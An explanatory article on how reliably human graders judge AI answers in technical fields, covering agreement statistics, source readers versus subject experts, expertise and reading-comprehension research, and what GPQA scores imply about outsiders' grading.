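# How Reliably Human Graders Judge AI Answers in Technical Fields

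## What does it mean for a grader of AI answers to be reliable?

AI systems now answer questions in mathematics, medicine, law, biology and other technical fields, where most people cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. People still do much of the checking. A grader is a person who reads an AI answer and gives a verdict on it. Some graders work in the field. Others compare the answer with relevant papers they have read, a correct solution or a marking guide. How reliable their verdicts are depends partly on what "reliable" means. Researchers use the word for several properties, and a grader can have some of them without the others.

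### What graders do and who uses the grades

In the simplest format, the grader marks each answer right or wrong, which suits questions with a single final result. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six physics benchmarks of this kind (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems). Answers are graded only on whether the final result is equivalent to the reference answer, the solution that the benchmark supplies as correct.

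Answers that run to several paragraphs are rarely just right or wrong, so graders score them, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria and points. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers each read 900 AI answers about the German clinical guideline on cancer of the oral cavity and scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity. A grader can also compare two AI answers to the same question and name the better one or declare a tie. This preference gives little information about correctness, because both answers may be wrong.

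Human grades are averaged to produce benchmark scores. Developers also train AI systems on them to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely, so a grader's mistake can end up in a system's behaviour. Human grades are also used to test autograders, which are AI systems that score answers in place of a person. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, researchers judged automatic methods against the mean score of three physicians. The physicians rated GPT-4's answers highest, so the researchers used those answers as the reference answers for some of the automatic methods. A mistaken belief shared by all three physicians would have affected that test through both the scores and the reference answers.

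### Source readers and subject experts

One question in the physics audit shows why it matters who the grader is. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted this theoretical physics question four times, and in three attempts it introduced an extra minus sign from a published paper. The paper is correct, but it computes a related, different quantity, and its sign does not apply to the one in the question.

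Two graders with that paper open can reach opposite verdicts on the answer. A source reader has read the paper carefully and can find any line in it, but has no working understanding of the subject. This grader finds the sign in print and passes the answer. A subject expert, who can reason in the subject beyond what any one text says, checks whether the quantity in the paper is the quantity in the question, finds that it isn't, and fails the answer. A professor grading outside their own specialty may well be a source reader.

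### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

Accuracy is the share of a grader's verdicts that match the ground truth, meaning the best available verdict on each answer. It counts two kinds of mistake together. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes as right, and the source reader's mistake over the minus sign adds to it. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the grader marks as wrong. An automatic evaluator in the physics audit made this second mistake when it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer read √6P/18, which is the same number. A person who compares symbols without doing the algebra would do the same. The two rates should be reported separately because the mistakes have different consequences. In medicine, a false acceptance can expose a patient to a wrong dose, while a false rejection mostly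 wastes a good answer.

Agreement is how often graders give the same verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. Researchers can measure it without knowing the ground truth, which Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes as the usual reason for measuring it. People who label data are normally creating the only labels there are, so researchers have nothing to check the labels against and instead check whether different people produce the same ones. Artstein calls agreement a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. An earlier survey by Artstein and Poesio (2008), *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explains that it is not sufficient because two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

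Consistency is a grader's agreement with their own earlier verdicts. A grader who passes an answer and later fails it must have been wrong at least once. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for AI-written text contain no data on their human graders' consistency, even where they report agreement between graders. So when agreement is low, we often can't tell whether the graders hold different views or each grader is inconsistent.

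### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement, the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, runs high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes this chance agreement out:

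κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their rejection rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two graders, and alpha can also treat near misses on a scale as smaller disagreements. Artstein reports that computational linguists have settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels, though they accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances.

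Kappa can be low even when graders almost always agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators judged whether 30 statements were supported. One judged all of them supported, and the other all but one. They agreed on 29 of 30, but their kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 29 out of 30. This problem often arises in grading strong AI systems, because few of their answers are wrong. In the physics audit, the best model's accuracy was close to 90% on five of the six benchmarks after the experts had corrected them.

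The same statistics can measure how well a grader's verdicts match their own on a second pass. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers graded six chatbots' answers about nerve-root pain in the lower back. Depending on the chatbot, kappa ranged from 0.70 to 1.0 between a reviewer's first and second passes, and from 0.54 to 0.85 between the two reviewers. These estimates are imprecise because there were only nine clinical questions per chatbot. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a sharper contrast on a different task, in which people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. Between people, alpha was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.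 Allowing a one-point change on a five-point scale is a lenient test, but the results suggest that people can judge consistently even when their colleagues disagree with them.

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It answers the question of how much of the variation in a table of scores comes from real differences between the answers, and how much from the graders. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, put it in general form, it is a ratio of variances, which for grading comes to this:

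ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + unwanted variance)

The unwanted variance in scores comes from the graders' random error and any consistent difference in how severely they grade. If it equals the variance between answers, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5. Values above 0.8 or 0.9 are often considered good or excellent, although Liljequist and colleagues add that the threshold should depend on the use.

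Different versions of the ICC can give very different values for the same grades. Suppose one grader scores five answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and a harsher colleague scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The colleague's scores are always three points lower, so the "consistency" version of the ICC, which ignores steady differences in severity, is 1. (This version doesn't measure one grader's consistency over time.) The "absolute agreement" version counts the gap as unwanted variance and is 0.36. If the pass mark is 6, the lenient grader passes all five answers and the harsh one passes two, so the absolute agreement version is the right one to use for pass-or-fail decisions.

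An ICC can also describe either a single grader or the average of a panel, and averaging cancels some of the error. The average of the three reviewers' scores for the oral cancer answers had an ICC of 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. The standard Spearman-Brown formula converts these to about 0.89 and 0.48 for a single reviewer. The single-reviewer figures are the relevant ones for a hospital that plans to have one person check each answer.

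Finally, the denominator grows with the variety of the answers, so graders can score well on a mixed set of answers even if they are guessing on part of it. Artstein describes four people who rated the replies of a computer character in a dialogue. Alpha was 0.79 over all the replies and 0.79 on the direct ones, but 0.10 on the evasive ones, which made up half the data. The raters could tell direct replies from evasions, but their agreement on how to rate the evasions was little better than chance. Graders who face a mixture of hopeless and plausible AI answers might likewise agree very well overall but hardly at all on the plausible answers, where their judgement matters most.

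### A hundred answers

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two source readers both pass all 80 right answers and the same 16 wrong ones, which follow the source closely enough to look correct. Two subject experts grade the same set. Each rejects 16 of the wrong answers, and they have 13 of these in common. Each also rejects 4 right answers, with no overlap, perhaps because a step looked suspicious or the method was unfamiliar.

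| | Two source readers | Two subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers each one passes | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| False acceptance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Right answers each one rejects | 0 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 5% |
| Accuracy of each | 84% | 92% |
| Observed agreement | 100% | 86% |
| Expected agreement | 92.3% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.56 |

Of the 100 answers, the two experts both reject 13, and each rejects another 7 that the other passes (3 wrong and 4 right). They both pass the remaining 73, so they agree on 86. Each expert passes 80 answers and rejects 20, so the agreement rate expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56.

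The source readers have a perfect kappa but a false acceptance rate of 80%. A project manager who applied the 0.8 convention would still keep them and send the experts back for more training. The readers' accuracy is 84%, but someone who passed all the answers without reading them would score 80%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers. If half of the hundred answers were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, each reader's accuracy would fall to 60% and each expert's only to 87.5%.

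Accurate graders must agree on most answers. On a right-or-wrong question, two graders can differ only if one of them is mistaken, so two people who each make 8 mistakes in 100 answers can disagree on at most 16. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. The source readers make 16 mistakes each and never disagree, because the same text misleads both of them. Guidelines for agreement studies require graders to work independently, but these two would make the same errors even if they worked separately, as long as they relied on the same document. Agreement therefore cannot show that graders understand what they are grading, although a lot of disagreement does show that something is wrong with the graders, the questions or the instructions.

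The experts' disagreements also help identify which answers need a third judgment. All 13 answers that both experts reject are wrong, as is one of the 73 that both pass. They split on the other 14, of which 6 are wrong and 8 are right. If a third person judged those 14 correctly, the panel's accuracy would rise to 99%. The source readers never disagree with each other, so they leave no split decisions for a third person to settle.

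Real data can show a similar gap. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI models score the same responses. On 25 items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about truthfulness, the students as a panel had a respectable ICC of 0.88, and the models as a panel had a respectable 0.82. The ICC between the students' average and the models' average was only 0.57. At least one group must have been far from the correct score on some items, but the agreement within each group doesn't help us tell which.

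Papers nonetheless readily treat agreement as evidence of quality. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of their annotations and that an automatic pipeline agreed with the experts on 95.7%. It concludes that the pipeline's annotations are comparable in quality to the experts'. These figures are good evidence that the pipeline can stand in for those experts, but not that the experts were right.

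### Where ground truth comes from

The example of the hundred answers assumed that exactly 20 were wrong. In practice someone has to establish that, and in technical fields few people can do it, and they are often busy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists the possible reasons an AI answer doesn't match a human reference: the AI is wrong, the human is wrong, or the question allows more than one defensible reading.

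The AI was wrong in the case of the borrowed minus sign. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) gives an example where the human was wrong, from a benchmark of science problems called SciBench. In the problem, event A has probability 0.8, event B has probability 0.5, and the probability that at least one happens is 0.9. The task is to find the probability that both happen. The AI answered 0.4, which is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9, but the benchmark's reference answer was 0.9. A grader who trusts the reference would reject the AI's answer, but one who understands probability would see that the reference is wrong, because both events cannot happen together more often than B happens. A question can also have more than one defensible reading. One question in the physics audit asked for the energy of a quantum system without saying which of two standard conventions applied, and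 the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

Such defects are common even where experts wrote the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the benchmark's biology and chemistry answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with the published literature. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked the whole benchmark using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final round of expert adjudication. They confirmed 668 questions without changes and repaired 1,143. They left the remaining 689, more than a quarter, as uncertain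 because the experts could not agree, or because the question needed unusual assumptions or knowledge that the team did not have.

Ansari and colleagues sorted 308 cases in which a benchmark had marked an AI answer wrong or their experts had found a fault. The question or reference answer was defective in 194, an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made the error in only 19. On four of the six benchmarks, though, the auditors looked only at questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. They could not find wrong answers that had been accepted there, so the audit provides little evidence of how often this happens. Even with dozens of physicists, the team reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark because it lacked time and people in the right subfields.

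Since certainty is so hard to get, researchers use substitutes. The most common is the verdict of several experts, taken as a majority or an average score. This works to the extent that the experts' errors are independent, and it brings back the problem with agreement. If the two source readers from the hundred answers sat on a panel with one of the experts, and the majority decided what is true, the readers would always outvote the expert and their measured accuracy would be 100%. If the 4 wrong answers they caught are among the 16 the expert caught, the expert would differ from the majority on 16 answers and drop to 84%, despite being the better grader. How often real experts agree varies a great deal by field, and so does the value of their majority.

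Mathematics has a stronger option, which is to write a proof in a formal language that a computer program such as Lean can check step by step. A proof that passes is a correct proof of the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. An AI answer in ordinary prose also has to be translated before the program can check it. In the empirical sciences, an experiment can test an AI answer, such as a prediction that a compound will bind to a protein. However, experiments take time and money and have errors of their own, and a correct prediction can rest on bad reasoning.

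A tester can also plant a mistake in an answer that experts have already verified and see whether a grader finds it. Because the tester knows where this seeded error is, the test measures false acceptance directly, without anyone having to settle a hard question from scratch. The result applies only to the kinds of mistakes the tester thought to plant.

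## What does reading the source material give a grader, and what does it leave out?

The source reader who passed the borrowed minus sign had read the paper correctly but still reached the wrong verdict. Research in two fields helps explain how this can happen. Sociologists have compared what people learn about a science from its papers with what they learn from its scientists, and psychologists have studied what readers take away from a text. Neither group set out to study grading, so applying their findings to the grading of AI answers requires some inference.

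### The ladder of expertise

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, ranked kinds of expertise in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. The lowest is what they call beer-mat knowledge, which *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in Physics World, describes as the level needed for a pub quiz. The next is popular understanding, which comes from serious journalism and popular books. This level is adequate only for settled science, according to a reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009).

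The next level up is primary source knowledge, which *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) defines as what a non-expert can acquire by diligently reading the journals without being part of the specialty's culture. A source reader who has worked through the relevant papers has this level of knowledge.

Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for months or years. Collins, who was not a physicist, began studying gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s and was joining in their technical conversations by the end of the decade. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall a heated argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave detector project. Collins maintained that work on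 a 40-metre prototype had not taught the team enough about noise to build 4-kilometre machines with confidence. He had taken the case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he was able to argue it with Barish.

The highest level is contributory expertise, which people gain by training and working in a field and which lets them contribute to it. People at this level are clearly subject experts. People with interactional expertise can talk fluently about the field, but whether they are also subject experts depends on how well that fluency lets them reason about it, which is disputed.

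According to Plaisance and Kennedy's *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (2014), Collins and Evans think that no amount of reading gives someone interactional expertise, because a specialty's language carries assumptions and nuances that its members never write down. A newcomer picks these up by spending time with the members.

### What a paper doesn't reveal about its own standing

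Practitioners seldom write down which papers they ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves with detectors on Earth, co-wrote a paper that linked signals from his detectors to bursts of gamma rays. The result, if right, would have deserved a Nobel Prize. But most of the field had stopped believing Weber's detections around 1975, and when Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he found nobody who had read the paper. An outsider who read it would have seen respectable and rather exciting physics.

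Scientists from a neighbouring area can make the same mistake. Reyes-Galindo co-wrote a physics paper that took its definition of acoustic radiation pressure from a 1978 article. The senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, approved the reference because the article was often cited and had appeared in a highly ranked journal. A referee from the core of the field objected that the article dealt with "a silly polemic" from the 1970s and that citing it might revive the dispute. Citation counts are little help here. Collins and colleagues found 93 citations of the 1978 article and eight of Weber's paper. Three of those eight were by Collins and one was by Weber's wife.

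In the best-known case, South African President Thabo Mbeki urged members of parliament in 1999 to read the online literature about the toxicity of AZT, a drug used against HIV. After reading some of the papers, he barred the public health service from using AZT to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Weinel (2007), in *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making*, classes Mbeki's knowledge as primary source knowledge. Some of the papers behind the controversy were by scientists who had once led the field, but experts no longer considered those papers sound. Weinel holds that the decision had tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies. A president's decision also has political causes, so we can't tell from this case how much of the damage came from reading without context.

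Collins and colleagues also ran disregarded papers through the software that the preprint server arXiv uses to pick out submissions for human review. The software compares a submission's vocabulary and writing style with those of established research. Over one year, it had flagged 88% of the physics submissions that moderators rejected, excluding those it could not process. It did not flag Weber's paper, and it would have accepted the 1978 acoustics article as normal, which shows that a paper can look entirely normal after its field has discarded it. This is weak evidence about people, because the software stood in for a lay reader but cannot follow an argument, and the researchers tested only four papers, which they chose because they already knew of their poor standing.

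Collins and colleagues stress that a claim accepted in the field can still be false. They recommend the current consensus only as the best guide for people who have to decide quickly. A grader who knows the consensus will therefore be misled whenever it is wrong, though this should happen much less often than a newcomer is misled by a discarded paper.

### Objections to the ladder

The Physics World reviewer disputes the order of the upper levels of expertise. To referee a paper on gravitational waves, the reviewer would choose a physicist from another field over a sociologist who can talk like a specialist. The physicist has done physics and can handle mathematics, instruments and data, which the reviewer thinks matters more than knowing which issues the specialists care about. Collins and Evans call the physicist's background "referred expertise", but the reviewer complains that they leave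 the idea undeveloped. Referred expertise matters for grading panels because they often have to include someone from a neighboring field.

Collins has defended the idea that a person can understand physics without the mathematics. Cardiff University's *Publications* page summarises a paper in which he compared reading a passage of physics first without working through the equations and then with them. He also asked physicists how much of the mathematics they had followed in the last paper they read. He concluded that mathematics is essential to physics but that not every physicist has to be good at it. That may well be true of a research community, where someone else can check the equations, but a person grading an AI answer alone has no colleague to catch any error in the algebra.

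Another objection is that deep understanding has to rest on practice. Ribeiro and Lima argued this in 2016, partly from trainees' reports that visiting their future workplace had helped them. Collins and Evans replied in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016) that this evidence was thin, because it did not show what longer and more intensive conversation could have achieved. They added that a criminologist can understand crime without stealing anything. They conjecture that someone who has only talked with practitioners can become as fluent as a practitioner, so that no test using language alone could tell the two apart, though they admit that this may be wrong and is hard to prove or disprove. Judging an AI answer written in prose is close to such a test, so if the conjecture held for grading, a fluent enough outsider could grade these answers as well as someone who works in the field.

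Other critics find the categories too loose or too strict. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, reports substantial inconsistencies and vagueness in how Collins and Evans distinguish the two kinds of expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy object that Collins and Evans identify interactional experts by whether they can pass for practitioners in conversation, which leaves out people with relevant knowledge who don't sound like specialists. A reviewer in *American Scientist* noted that the book does not specify how much interactional expertise would be enough for a juror or a patient. Someone recruiting graders would also have to decide how much is enough.

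These disputes are mostly about what should count as expertise beyond the ability to read the papers. They do little to weaken the case against relying on papers alone, but that case covers only one kind of mistake. In the physics audit, the source reader was wrong about what the paper with the minus sign described, and nothing in the audit suggests that physicists had stopped trusting that paper.

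### Remembering a text and understanding what it describes

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished two levels at which people understand a text, which he and Rawson explain in *Comprehension*. The textbase is the meaning that the text itself expresses, made up of separate statements, the links between them and the topics that organise them. The situation model is a mental model of what the text is about, and readers generally have to combine the text with prior knowledge to build one.

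In one simple example, people read that a turtle sat on a log and then, in a second sentence, that a fish swam under it. They immediately conclude that the turtle was above the fish, though neither sentence states this. They can do so because they know about logs and water and can picture the scene.

On technical subjects, many readers lack the knowledge to infer what a passage leaves unstated. Kintsch and Rawson take a passage explaining that blood passes from the upper chambers of the heart to the lower ones through valves, which open one way like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase, meaning an accurate grasp of what the text says, can repeat the passage and name its topic, answer questions such as "What are the openings called?" and "Which way do they open?", and check whether somebody else's summary matches. But Kintsch and Rawson say that this reader could not make correct inferences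 about how the heart works. For example, someone who can picture the chambers will see that if a valve fails to close fully, some blood flows back into the upper chamber when the lower one contracts. The passage doesn't mention this, so a reader who can't picture the chambers won't find the answer by searching it again.

Kintsch and Rawson do not claim that the brain stores the textbase and the situation model separately. Most readers of a technical paper probably have a good textbase but an incomplete situation model, and they can answer some inference questions but not others.

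Experiments support the distinction. In *Background Knowledge and Comprehension*, second-grade pupils read a passage about spiders. Those who already knew more about spiders did significantly better on questions that required inference, but not on questions the passage answered directly. In other research, on science texts, readers who could look back at the text during the test did better on questions about its content, and readers prompted to explain the material as they read did better on inference questions. Graders usually have the source open, which should help them check whether an answer matches it but may do little to help them judge what follows from it.

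### How much prior knowledge matters

The best-known study of prior knowledge and reading, *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988), tested 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils on their knowledge of baseball and selected 64 of them. Half were good readers, above the 70th percentile on a standard comprehension test, and half were poor readers, below the 30th. Applying the same cut-offs to baseball knowledge gave four groups of 16.

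Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part the pupil re-enacted the play by moving wooden figures on a model field and then retold it. The researchers counted how many of the text's 197 statements the pupil recalled.

| Group | Statements recalled (of 197) | Correct moves (of 40) | Errors in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 131.5 | 31.4 | 0.1 |
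| Poor readers who knew baseball | 113.8 | 27.5 | 0.7 |
| Good readers who did not | 68.4 | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| Poor readers who did not | 48.4 | 13.9 | 3.6 |

Poor readers who knew baseball recalled about two-thirds more than good readers who didn't. The re-enactment is more relevant to grading, because pupils have to understand the situation to know where a runner ends up after a play. The good readers without baseball knowledge did worse here too, and they made three times as many errors.

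Reading skill may still have mattered in the study. Good readers scored somewhat higher at both levels of knowledge, and with groups of 16, the absence of a statistically significant effect is weak evidence that there was none. Recht and Leslie selected pupils who already knew baseball rather than teaching it to them, so interest in the game could explain some of the difference attributed to knowledge. *Some context on context* (2020) notes that the usual interpretation of the study encourages the idea that readers needn't pay close attention to a text. Inattentive reading would be a bad habit for a subject expert who is grading.

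More recent research suggests that a little background knowledge may not help much. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, gave 3,534 high-school students a test of background knowledge about ecology and then a reading-comprehension test on the same topic. They fitted the scores with a line whose slope could change at one point. The coefficient linking comprehension to knowledge was 0.18 below that point and 0.81 above it.

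The Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension* reports that the relationship between background knowledge and comprehension changes at a threshold of about 59% correct on the knowledge test. The comprehension test had 34 items, some of which asked students to recognise incorrect information or apply what they had read more broadly. Those tasks are closer to grading than recall is. Knowledge of a different topic did not fully explain the pattern. Recognising basic words such as "habitat" and "species" as part of the topic was a better predictor of which side of the threshold a student fell on than recognising rarer words such as "bioremediation".

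If something similar holds for research papers, a grader far below the threshold would gain little from reading one more background article. This is very uncertain, because the students were reading school texts on a single topic and the 59% figure is specific to that test. A nearly flat line among the lowest scorers can also appear when a comprehension test is too hard to detect small differences between them.

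### Readers misjudge their own understanding

Research on how well people judge their own comprehension suggests that graders who read the source often can't tell when they haven't understood it, so they may not decline to grade when they should. In the standard design, each person reads several texts, rates how well they understood each one, and takes a test on each. Researchers then correlate the ratings with the test scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that people know exactly which texts they understood best, and 0 would mean that their ratings don't predict their scores at all. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko reported an average of 0.27 in a 2007 review, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Anja Prinz, Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer found about 0.24. The participants were mostly students, and experienced professionals may know their limits better. Even so, asking graders whether they understood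 the paper looks like a poor way to select them.

People seem especially prone to overestimate how well they understand explanations. In Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and locks, then wrote out, step by step, how the devices worked. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower. People were much less overconfident about their knowledge of procedures or the plots of films. Someone who can't recall a plot notices, but someone with a vague sense of how a lock works mistakes it for understanding until asked for the steps. A grader who has just followed a paper's explanation may make the same mistake, and grading an answer right or wrong never requires them to write the explanation out.

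Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found in *Searching for Explanations* (2015) that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated themselves as better able to answer questions on unrelated topics. The effect remained when the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. Graders who search for background on an unfamiliar question might therefore become more confident than the search justifies.

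### What a source reader should catch and miss

These findings suggest that graders who read the source should do well when they can find the error by comparing the answer with the text, and badly when they have to reason about the situation the text describes. This is still a hypothesis, because almost none of the research above measured people grading.

The kinds of error are easiest to compare in an invented case. A guideline recommends 500 mg of a drug twice a day, with food, for adults with normal kidney function. Patients with badly impaired kidneys need half that dose because the kidneys clear the drug from the body, but the guideline does not cover these patients. Some of the AI answers below concern a healthy adult, and the others concern a woman with a blood creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL. A doctor would recognize that this figure suggests badly impaired kidneys, but the question does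 not explain it.

| AI answer | Type | Correct verdict | Predicted verdict of a source reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult: "The guideline recommends 750 mg" | Misquotation | Wrong | Wrong |
| Healthy adult: "Take it on an empty stomach" | Contradiction of the text | Wrong | Wrong |
| Healthy adult: gives the dose but does not mention food | Omission | Wrong | Wrong |
| Woman with high creatinine: "500 mg twice a day" | True statement applied outside its conditions | Wrong | Right |
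| Woman with high creatinine: "Standard clearance considerations show that the usual dose is safe" | Gap covered by standard wording | Wrong | Right |
| Woman with high creatinine: "250 mg twice a day" | Correct answer that departs from the source | Right | Wrong |

Catching the errors in the first three rows is useful. Collins and colleagues describe how the public came to believe that a notorious 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and others had linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Even a casual reading would have shown that the paper contained no evidence for that link, but most journalists missed this. A grader who reads the paper should reject an AI answer that repeats the claim.

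Omissions are the least certain of the three. A source reader can compare the answer with the guideline line by line and see that it leaves out food, but then has to decide whether that matters. Recht and Leslie asked their pupils to sort sentences from the baseball story by importance and compared the results with experts' choices. Pupils who knew the game matched the experts on about 7.6 of 16 points and the others on about 6.4, a small but statistically significant difference. A source reader might therefore penalise trivial omissions along with serious ones.

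In the fourth row, the guideline states the condition, normal kidney function. A grader who reads it carefully might look up creatinine and discover the problem, but most probably won't, because nothing in the wording connects the creatinine number to the kidneys. In the fifth row, the AI answer claims that someone has checked the dose against the drug's clearance, using the kind of phrase found in medical texts when someone has done so. A grader who can't do the check has only that phrase to go on. Mathematical proofs leave plenty of room for the same problem, since mathematicians routinely skip steps they consider standard.

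The last row adds to the false rejection rate because the guideline doesn't mention a 250 mg dose. The ladder of expertise suggests another kind of false acceptance, where a grader accepts an AI answer that accurately reports a paper experts in the field have rejected.

If the prediction is right, source readers and subject experts should wrongly accept misquotations and contradictions at similar rates, but statements applied outside their conditions at very different rates. Experts might even do worse on misquotations if they trust their memory and don't open the source. Research on self-judgement suggests that source readers will feel about as sure of their verdicts in the last three rows as in the first three.

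The prediction would be wrong if graders who read the source caught the creatinine error about as often as doctors did. It might also hold for lay readers but not for scientists from neighbouring fields, as the Physics World reviewer would presumably expect. A chemist who has never prescribed a drug may still wonder why the question includes a creatinine level.

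## How much do graders who lack the subject miss?

The best-known figures on how people perform outside their own field come from a test of answering questions, not grading answers. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists tried to write questions that a clever outsider could not answer with a search engine. Each has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right, and skilled people from other fields, who could use the web, got 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks AI systems' scores.

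The outsiders tried hard but scored only about nine points above chance. According to an NYU blog post by one of GPQA's creators, three of them attempted each question, they spent over 35 minutes on it on average, and correct answers earned large bonuses.

The specialists' 65% probably understates what they knew. GPQA reports, from a reading of every specialist's response, that in a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question's author, the specialist had explicitly admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The remaining disagreements include both faulty questions and mistakes that nobody admitted. If all of them came from faulty questions, the specialists were right on 65 of every 74 sound questions, or 88%. That is an upper limit, but the real gap between specialists and outsiders is likely to be wider than 65% against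 34%.

### How filtering distorts the figures

Most people now use a subset of GPQA called Diamond, which has 198 questions. A question could enter it only if both specialists had answered correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. These specialists will therefore score well on Diamond whatever their skill, because their answers helped determine which questions were included. The NYU post gives the specialists' score as 65% on the complete, unfiltered set, although Artificial Analysis reports that figure for Diamond. The outsiders' 34% usually appears beside it and presumably comes from the complete set too.

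Filtering on the outsiders' failures would have the opposite effect. Suppose three outsiders each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, and a benchmark's makers keep a question only if at least two of the three fail. On the remaining questions, the three will have averaged about 20%, which is worse than guessing, but a fourth outsider of equal skill would still get 34%. Benchmark makers who publicize outsiders' low scores should therefore report either the scores before filtering or the scores of new people who weren't used for filtering.

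### From answering to grading

Choosing among four options is a form of grading, because anyone who could reliably tell whether each option was right would choose the correct one. So people who score 34% can't be judging the options reliably.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how unreliable they are. Imagine a grader who considers each option separately and has the same chance, e, of passing a wrong option as of rejecting the right one. The grader then picks at random among the options that passed, or among all four if none did. The expected score is:

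score = (1 − e) × [1 − (1 − e)⁴] / 4e + e × (1 − e)³ / 4

The first term covers cases where the right option passes, though the grader may have to choose between it and wrong ones that also pass. The second covers cases where no option passes and the grader guesses.

| Chance of misjudging each option | Expected score on four-option questions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 35% |
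| 50% (a coin toss) | 25% |

On this model, the outsiders' 34% corresponds to misjudging about two options in five, and the specialists' 65% to misjudging fewer than one in five. Real people compare the options and eliminate the implausible ones rather than judging each separately, which should make choosing easier than judging a single answer on its own. The model may therefore underestimate how often outsiders misjudge single answers.

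It may be too harsh in another respect, because an AI answer usually shows its reasoning, and following a solution can be much easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid in a minute or two. But the rules of sudoku are simple and the checker knows them, whereas an outsider grading physics often doesn't know the equivalent rules.

An example of those rules comes from a GPQA question about how noise changes a quantum state. A specialist who had made a careless mistake on it said afterwards that the right option could be found by eliminating those that failed certain mathematical conditions. Another specialist noticed that the question misused a technical term. The question also had a wrong coefficient, but a physicist who later contacted the creators could still tell that the listed answer was correct. An outsider might follow every line of a worked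 solution without knowing that those mathematical conditions exist.

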